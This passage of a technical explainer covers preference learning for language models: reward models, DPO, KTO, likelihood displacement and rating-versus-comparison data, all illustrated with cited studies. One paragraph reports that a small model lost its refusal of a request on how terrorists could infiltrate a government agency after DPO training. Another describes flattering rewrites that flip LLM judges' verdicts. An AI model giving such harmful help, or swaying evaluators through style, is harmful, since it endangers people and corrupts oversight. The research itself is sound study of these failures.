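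Edited answers are likely to violate the condition. If a staff member rewrites Answer A to produce Answer C, the chosen answer depends on the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for such data, which would include the edited answers in Llama 3's rankings. Some dependent data still fit the model, so dependence alone doesn't prove it wrong.

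Even when the assumption holds, some datasets produce more accurate reward models than others. Large gaps between the true scores help, because a small error in the predicted scores won't reverse the order. High connectivity, the paper's term for how well the training pairs reveal the differences that matter at test time, also helps. The team trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following. Two datasets about helpfulness and safety had low connectivity to the test data, and their models reached accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP had smaller gaps but the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The fourth dataset, which came from the same source as the test data, had high connectivity and the largest gaps, and its model reached 82%.

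### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model's probabilities if the reward model's job is to pick the best of several answers, because any scores that put the answers in the right order will do. The researchers train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer at a time, whether it was chosen or rejected, then use the classifier's output, before its conversion to a probability, as the score.

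Converting pairs into good/bad labels, as TRL does, would label Answer A bad after it lost to Answer C. The labels don't have to be true in an absolute sense, because the classifier learns how often similar answers win, and better answers win more often if the pairs are random. When chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, a perfect classifier's output is $\log(p_+/p_-)$, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry score.

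In more than 12,000 training runs, the team used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so real data may well be in the range that favours classifiers. However, the labels again came from an existing reward model with added noise, so the mistakes were mostly on pairs of answers that the model scored similarly. Human errors such as a shared preference for long answers don't follow that pattern. The reward models being tested were also small networks or decision trees that used a language model's numerical summary of the text, rather than full language models.

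The argument about order also depends on how developers use the scores. It holds for picking the best of several answers, but the penalised objective also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Multiplying the rewards of Answers A and B by ten keeps their order, but the best policy in the earlier example would then give Answer A almost every time instead of 65% of the time. A developer who trains a policy on a classifier's scores would therefore have to choose $\beta$ again, and if the classifier stretches some gaps more than others, no single value of $\beta$ will correct the difference.

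## Training on feedback without a reward model

Reinforcement learning with a reward model is often unstable, and it is slow because the policy has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss similar to the one used to train a reward model.

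### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective as before, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, $\beta$ was 0.5, Answer A had a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1.2, and Answer B had a reference probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.2. The products are 2.20 for A and 1.19 for B, so $Z(x)$ is 3.40 and the best policy gives Answer A about 65% of the time, matching the earlier table.

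A real model can write so many answers that nobody can calculate $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues therefore rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For Answer A this gives 0.59 + 0.61 = 1.20, and for Answer B −0.41 + 0.61 = 0.20. The second term is 0.61 both times because it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the first term into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the best one, gives the DPO loss:

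$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt so that the unknown term cancels. With only a thumbs-up on Answer A, the unknown 0.61 would stay in the formula. Pairing Answer A with an answer to a prompt about keyboards would leave the difference between two unknown terms.

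Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\beta$ times one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can produce degenerate text without this weighting. They recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference model. If it isn't available, they fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that instead.

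### A chosen answer is not a target

The loss depends on the two answers' probabilities only through the difference between their log-ratios. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The table compares two possible results of training on the same pair, with $\beta$ = 0.1.

| | First policy | Second policy |
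|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer's log-ratio | +2 | −4 |
| Chosen answer's probability | 7.4 times the reference | 1/55 of the reference |
| Rejected answer's log-ratio | −3 | −9 |
| Rejected answer's probability | 1/20 of the reference | 1/8,100 of the reference |
| Difference times $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The second policy has the same loss as the first, even though it has almost stopped producing the chosen answer. If the chosen answer were a demonstration, the first policy's supervised fine-tuning loss would be 2 lower than the reference model's, and the second policy's would be 4 higher.

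When training lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the probability of other answers must rise. In the shop example, if Answer A is preferred to Answer B, some of the probability may go to Answer C, the polite and correct refusal, which would be an improvement. It may also go to a refusal that gives the wrong deadline. The comparison between A and B contains no information about either refusal.

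### Falling probability and its remedies

Researchers call this fall "likelihood displacement", and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. Displacement can also make a model less safe. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment with Google's small model Gemma-2B-it, which at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. The model complied after DPO moved probability away from its refusals.

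The loss never directly lowers the probability of a chosen answer, so the fall must be a side effect of other changes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on 64 prompts. One training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. When many pairs were combined, updates from one pair also affected related answers in others, which may be how a chosen answer loses probability. Similarity within a pair also seems to matter. If a model represents two refusals in nearly the same way, making one less likely can make the other less likely too.

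Developers have tried to prevent this in several ways. One adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. Another, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 1, the loss of the second policy in the table would rise from 0.47 to 0.64, and the first policy's loss would not change. A third removes pairs whose answers have representations in the model that are too similar, as measured by the CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score.

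In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies on a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The training comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs of answers scored by language models. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

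| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Cal-DPO, another modified loss | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |

Every remedy did worse than plain DPO, so preventing the fall doesn't guarantee better answers. In the AIHF experiments, however, adding the fine-tuning loss to DPO raised the average benchmark score by about one point. The developers of a Polish language model also chose DPO-Positive, and their *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) notes that it helps most when the two answers differ by only a few edits. But *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive has much the same shortcomings as DPO. The shop has most reason to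 try these remedies if its pairs are a draft and a lightly edited version.

### Why many pairs stay in the wrong order

DPO's loss measures change from the reference model, so it can fall while the rejected answer remains more likely than the chosen one. The first policy in the example raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the rejected answer had been 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, it would still be almost seven times as likely after training.

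Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often models give the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. On one validation set, four well-known models with about 7 billion parameters scored 40–42%, or 53–54% after an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters because longer texts have lower probabilities and people often prefer the longer answer.

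The team also derived how low the loss must go. If the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when

$$L_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the DPO loss on a pair has to fall to 0.41 before the preferred answer becomes as likely as the rejected one, if the rejected answer starts out 1,000 times as likely, and to 0.22 if it starts out a million times as likely. Ratios this large are quite possible for long answers, because small differences multiply over hundreds of tokens. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest.

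The penalty for drifting from the reference model explains only some of these errors. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the rejected one by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. That is too little to overcome initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against the chosen answer. But the team estimated that, without the length adjustment, perfect training of the four models would typically have ranked 93–99% of the pairs correctly.

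A model with low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily write bad answers, because in use it writes its own answer and may never produce either of the two in the dataset. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a test of quality. During DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate at first rose together, but as the policy moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

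Later work suggests that focusing on correct rankings works better than trying harder to fix wrong ones. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly and less to those it ranks wrongly. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an LLM judge.

### Pairs with nearly equal scores

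When two answers are almost equally good, DPO still trains the model against one of them. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have scores less than one point apart. Pang and colleagues divided the dataset into three groups by the size of this gap and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The models performed worse as the gap got smaller.

Many developers discard such pairs, but Pang and colleagues use them as demonstrations in a method called MixDPO. They first train with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest, and then fine-tune on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B trained with MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO, and an ordinary win rate of 36.7%, compared with 16.8%. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO, 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

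The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 reduced the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 reduced the win rate to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. The team compared cutoffs on the same benchmark it used to measure the large gain, so picking the best-scoring cutoff may account for part of that gain. Chosen answers are also not good demonstrations in general. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on all of UltraFeedback's chosen answers, without DPO, gave a length-controlled win rate of 0.3%, far below the starting model's 3.7%.

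In the same paper, the team tested whether the absolute quality of a pair matters by training with DPO on either 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high score or 2,000 in which both had the same low score.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Both answers good | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Both answers bad | 2.9% | 3.3% |

These are length-controlled win rates. Good pairs did slightly better than bad ones for Mistral and slightly worse for Llama, and the differences are small enough to be noise. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than that of the gap, but the results hardly support even a slight effect. Because the scores were equal, there was also no reason to call one answer chosen and the other rejected, so the test provides little evidence about a pair such as Answers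 B and D, which are both bad but clearly differ.

### KTO and its reference point

Much real feedback, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks, concerns one answer at a time, which DPO can't use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for it. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and that losses affect them more than gains of the same size. For an answer with log-ratio $q$, the KTO loss is

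$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(q-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-q)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. It plays the role of the rejected answer in DPO. The loss falls when a good answer's log-ratio rises above this average or a bad answer's drops below it. If the policy makes a good answer more likely through a crude change to everything it writes, $z_0$ rises too, so the loss falls only slightly.

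Sampling new answers to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, so the software estimates it from the training data. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased but takes little computation. Removing $z_0$ lowered the score by about four points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by nearly as much on the reasoning test BBH.

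KTO's loss for the chosen answer differs between the two policies in the DPO example. With $z_0 = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights equal to 1, the loss for a chosen answer labelled good rises from 0.48 at a log-ratio of +2 to 0.62 at −4, so KTO penalizes the fall in its probability. But if the rejected answer is labelled bad, its loss falls from 0.40 to 0.27, and the total loss barely changes, from 0.88 to 0.89.

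The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers treat gains and losses differently. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO doesn't count losses more heavily, although the theory behind it does. The weights can also compensate for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If the shop has 100 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, it could leave $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. A developer who mainly wants to prevent toxic answers might give the bad examples more total weight instead.

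DPO gives the most weight in the gradient to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, while KTO gives the most weight to examples near the reference point and less to those further away in either direction. If a good answer's log-ratio is so low that $\beta(q-z_0)$ is −5, its weight is less than 3% of the maximum. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it can also mean that the policy learns little from examples that are correct and difficult.

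### KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues started with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further on UltraFeedback with each method. For KTO, they split every pair into a good and a bad example. In a second version, they kept only one answer per prompt.

| Training | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
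| Fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% | 57.2% | 30.1% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 30.1% |
| KTO, both answers | 53.5% | 52.6% | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |

The large gain in mathematics has some independent support. In Pang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a KTO version of Mistral-7B scored 39.0% and a DPO version 30.5%. KTO also led with Llama-3-8B, by 55.5% to 52.5%. But it did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which scores answers by a judge's preference. There, the KTO version of Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 4.3%, against 9.4% for the DPO version.

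KTO works well on unbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B, they could discard up to 90% of the good examples and KTO still did better than DPO on the full data. They recommend KTO for feedback already labeled good or bad, especially when one label is much more common. For comparisons, they expect DPO to do better when people's choices are consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

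### What splitting a pair assumes

Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs the same way TRL does, though they call it "a naive assumption" that every chosen answer is good and every rejected one bad. If Answer B was chosen over the even more generous Answer D, KTO treats B as good, so its loss falls as B's false promise becomes more likely. DPO can also reinforce that promise, but its loss depends only on whether B becomes more likely relative to D.

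Splitting can also give one answer contradictory labels. Suppose a labeller ranks Answer C first, Answer A second and Answer B third, which produces three comparisons. Splitting them gives C two good labels, B two bad labels, and A one of each. With equal weights, the two losses for A add up to 1 whatever its probability, so A has no direct effect on training. With only the comparison between C and A, KTO would lower A's probability.

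KTO may do well on split pairs for the same reason as the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained on them: over a large dataset, better answers still get more good labels. The experiments with one answer per prompt show that KTO doesn't need both answers from a pair, but their labels still came from comparisons. They provide little evidence of how KTO would perform on thumbs-up clicks, where users decide for themselves what counts as good. A team that also has 1–7 ratings can avoid assuming that the preferred answer is good and the other is bad by setting a pass mark and labelling each answer by its own score.

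### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning with PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later results often favoured PPO. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), two studies from 2024 found that carefully tuned PPO with a reward model can outperform DPO. The two methods differ in both their training algorithm and their use of the data, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters.

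In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train policies with and without a reward model. They trained one policy with ordinary DPO on human comparisons of summaries, and a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. A second policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With the same number of training steps, the second policy won more often, according to GPT-4o. Applying the same procedure to the finished DPO policy also improved it, with no new human feedback.

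This is surprising, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. They tested several explanations for the gap. Adding more prompts, which almost tripled the training set, barely helped, so the quantity of new answers is probably not the reason. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from a limited set of comparisons. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

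Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. A policy trained with DPO can also act as a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio as its score. They trained such implicit reward models and conventional ones on the same comparisons with the same loss. When the task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the conventional one 98.0%. The implicit model did this without being able to write a single correct route, so the difficulty of generating can't be the general reason implicit models do worse.

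Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. A conventional reward model scores a representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so its score depends on the exact words. Raising the probability of "can't" in a refusal lowers that of "won't", so an equally good refusal may score lower. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the conventional models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

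The contrast is less extreme with realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, the conventional models were usually more accurate on new answers from the same dataset, and on answers that the team had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which differed much more from the training data, the implicit models did as well or better.

In theory, too, either method can produce the better policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the result depends on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent what people want. They also construct a case with a sparse reward in which training with a reward model needs far fewer comparisons.

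The source of the comparisons matters. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human data with comparisons of the fine-tuned model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. With this data, a first round using the reward model only roughly matched ordinary DPO, but a second round, starting from the DPO policy, still brought an improvement. A reward model does not always improve results. The Bielik team trained one on Polish preference data and used it with PPO, but saw no improvement over DPO.

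## Rating and comparing the same answers

Most reward models and DPO policies learn from comparisons, but many datasets contain only scores. Converting the scores into comparisons assumes that people who score two answers separately would choose the higher-scored one if they saw both together. Two studies collected both scores and choices for the same answers, and their results seem to conflict on this point.

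### Scores and choices for 500 pairs

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used answers that Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, had written to everyday instructions. Labellers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Independently of this, labellers also saw the answers in pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. The team turned each pair of scores into a verdict and checked it against the direct choice. The verdicts differed for 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people labelled, and for 58% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 labelled. (The paper's introduction gives the two percentages the other way round, but its detailed results support this order.)

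The table shows how the human verdicts combined, as shares of all pairs.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ties cause most of the disagreement. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner, which the team counted as a full disagreement. The methods gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. For GPT-3.5, 49% of pairs had a tie under only one method and 9% had opposite winners.

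Ties were common partly because one model wrote all the answers, which were often similar in quality. About 80% of the scores were above 4, which left few whole numbers to separate the answers. The team also had GPT-3.5 judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed.

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people with a more generous rule, which gave half credit if only one of the two verdicts was a tie. By that rule, one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule applied to the table gives a 63.1% match between scores and choices. Changing the format therefore altered the verdicts about as much as changing the labeller did, so much of the 59.4% may be ordinary noise.

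In one example, labellers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but labellers who scored the same answers marked the dense one down heavily because it didn't follow the instructions.

The format also affected which model looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table gives the gain in win rate over a randomly picked Alpaca answer.

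| Reward model's training data | Gain when people chose between answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

A developer who had evaluated only by comparison would have concluded that comparisons are twice as useful for training, but they had no advantage when the evaluation used scores. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and when the team converted the scores into comparisons before training. The latter result suggests that the labels, not the different loss functions, cause the pattern.

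### Scores and preferences in HelpSteer2

In the second study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024), Wang and colleagues had annotators score both answers to a prompt and then say which was better and by how much. After averaging and filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

Here the preferences and helpfulness scores agreed well. Across about 9,100 pairs, including those whose average preference rounded to zero, the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, the scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. When they slightly preferred one, the most common difference was one point.

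The preferences also captured differences that the scores missed. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and in 45.5% of these the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. For instance, two polite refusals might both deserve a 3 even though one explains the deadline more clearly. Another 7.4% of all pairs had different scores but no overall preference. Together, these cases make up about 20% of pairs, compared with 45% in the human data from Bansal and colleagues.

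Because the ratings and comparisons covered the same answers, the team could also fairly compare regression with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested each one on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, basic loss | 91.5 |
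| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then basic loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart, about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 comparisons, which is too little to favour either. The basic loss did worse, probably because it ignores how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. The difference between two scores also contains this information. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the highest score, but only training with the scaled loss improved on the initial regression model, so the benefit of using both kinds of data depended on the loss.

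The finished models also differed in the scale of their outputs, which RewardBench does not measure. The regression model's outputs mostly stayed between 0 and 4, a scale on which each number has a written definition. The strongest comparison-trained model's outputs have no fixed zero point and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

RewardBench has since proved fairly easy. The conventional reward models in the 2025 PaTaRM experiments did much worse on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. The near-tie between regression and Bradley–Terry training might not hold on harder comparisons.

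### Why the two results seem to conflict

In HelpSteer2, annotators saw both answers while scoring them, so their scores were already partly comparisons. An annotator who thought Answer C was better than Answer A could give C a 4 and A a 3. The same annotators stated their preference immediately afterwards and had an obvious reason to keep it consistent with their scores. Bansal and colleagues' labellers, by contrast, scored each answer without seeing the other.

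HelpSteer2 also averaged several people's labels, which removes much of the noise. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each person identifies it 70% of the time, whether by scoring both answers or by choosing between them. One person's scores will then agree with another person's choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although both methods measure the same thing. If five people score the answers and five others choose between them, the majority in each group is right 84% of the time, and the two majorities agree 73% of the time.

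Filtering raised the agreement further. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489, which indicates moderate agreement between annotators. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the team removed outlying judgements and disputed pairs, as they had with the ratings, and to 0.878 without the pairs whose overall preference was zero. The strong match between scores and preferences was therefore found in filtered consensus judgements. A project that collects one judgement per answer has data more like the raw judgements.

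The two headline figures also measure different things. If one answer is judged "slightly better" than another but their scores are equal, Bansal and colleagues count a disagreement, while the correlation hardly changes. Correlation also tends to be higher when answers vary more in quality, and HelpSteer2's answers came from several models.

A more recent dataset, from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the format from that of the rater. The same experts rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Their rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when the team equalised the numbers. The result suggests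 that format matters even when the people and the material stay the same, although the material here was paintings rather than answers to customers.

### Turning ratings into pairs

UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the DPO experiments described earlier, began as a set of ratings. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave it all four answers to a prompt at once to try to keep its scoring standard consistent.

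GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score in a separate request, without seeing the other three. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four detailed scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same public comparisons to both. The two models predicted human choices about equally well on three test sets. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on detailed scores was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the other model. Scoring the answers together or rating four aspects separately may have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

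*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which describes a small chat model from Hugging Face, introduced the usual way to turn UltraFeedback into comparisons. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average score becomes the chosen answer, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. The conversion would start from this table of invented scores for the shop's four answers to the day-20 customer.

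| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: polite, correct refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| A: curt, correct refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 |
| B: friendly false promise | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| D: false promise and a free headset | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

Answer C is always chosen, and A, B and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected answer paired with it. The resulting record looks the same whether C won by 0.5 points or 3.5, and it no longer shows that A's only fault was its tone. The conversion also keeps just one of the six possible pairs, so the data no longer include the large gap between A and B.

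Tunstall and colleagues preferred to choose the rejected answer at random, rather than always use the lowest-scored one, because this makes the pairs more varied and harder to learn from. If the shop always paired C with D, training would mostly teach the model not to give away headsets. But random selection also produces more pairs with small gaps, and Pang and colleagues found DPO least effective on such pairs.

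Averaging also settles conflicts between values without anyone deciding how to settle them. Suppose one answer gets 5 for truthfulness and 2 for helpfulness, another gets 2 and 5, and their other scores are equal. Their averages tie, so one extra point for honesty would determine which answer the model learns to prefer. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper on the converted labels, similarly argues that when safety conflicts with helpfulness, a single verdict has to favour one of them.

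Converted ratings can still train useful models. Cui and colleagues' reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time on average, better than the earlier open reward models they tested. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, scored 7.34 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at 6.86. However, GPT-4 graded both the benchmark and the training data, so part of Zephyr's lead may reflect biases in GPT-4's grading.

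In early experiments, however, Wang and colleagues found comparisons derived from HelpSteer2's scores "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models, though they give no figures in their main account. They attribute this to people having different expectations when they rate answers than when they must pick a winner. Converting scores to comparisons would also discard the 27% of pairs in their data with equal helpfulness scores, nearly half of which had a clear winner.

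### LLM judges that see one answer or two

The UltraFeedback labels came from an LLM judge. Developers can ask an LLM judge for a score or for a winner, just as they can with people. When they ask for scores, they can show the judge one answer at a time or both together.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style misleads a judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which the judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style without changing its facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when four open models chose between the answers, and about 9% when the same models scored each answer separately.

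These percentages measure how often the judge changed its verdict, not how often it was wrong. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict, but its scores would be useless. Separate scores seem to miss small differences. In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions and differed only in style. The judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. A tie was correct for these pairs, but identical scores could also hide a real difference between two good refusals.

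Tripathi and colleagues therefore also used pairs with a known better answer, in which one answer followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or all of them. With the style unchanged, judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two directly or scored them separately. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy hardly changed with separate scores, so their stability isn't just a failure to detect differences in quality.

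Direct comparison also allows contradictions that separate scores rule out. On UltraFeedback answers, two Llama 3 judges gave preferences that didn't fit a consistent order in 8–11% of cases. When the judges ranked three answers, replacing the third reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases, depending on the model and the order in which the answers appeared. An UltraFeedback score may therefore depend partly on which three other answers GPT-4 saw with it.

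The evidence for showing two answers together comes from *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which presents 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties with human scores from 1 to 5. Eight models scored the test answers, either one at a time or two together. The team called scoring two together "pairwise", but the models didn't have to name a winner. The team inferred the preference from the two scores and compared it with the preference implied by the human scores.

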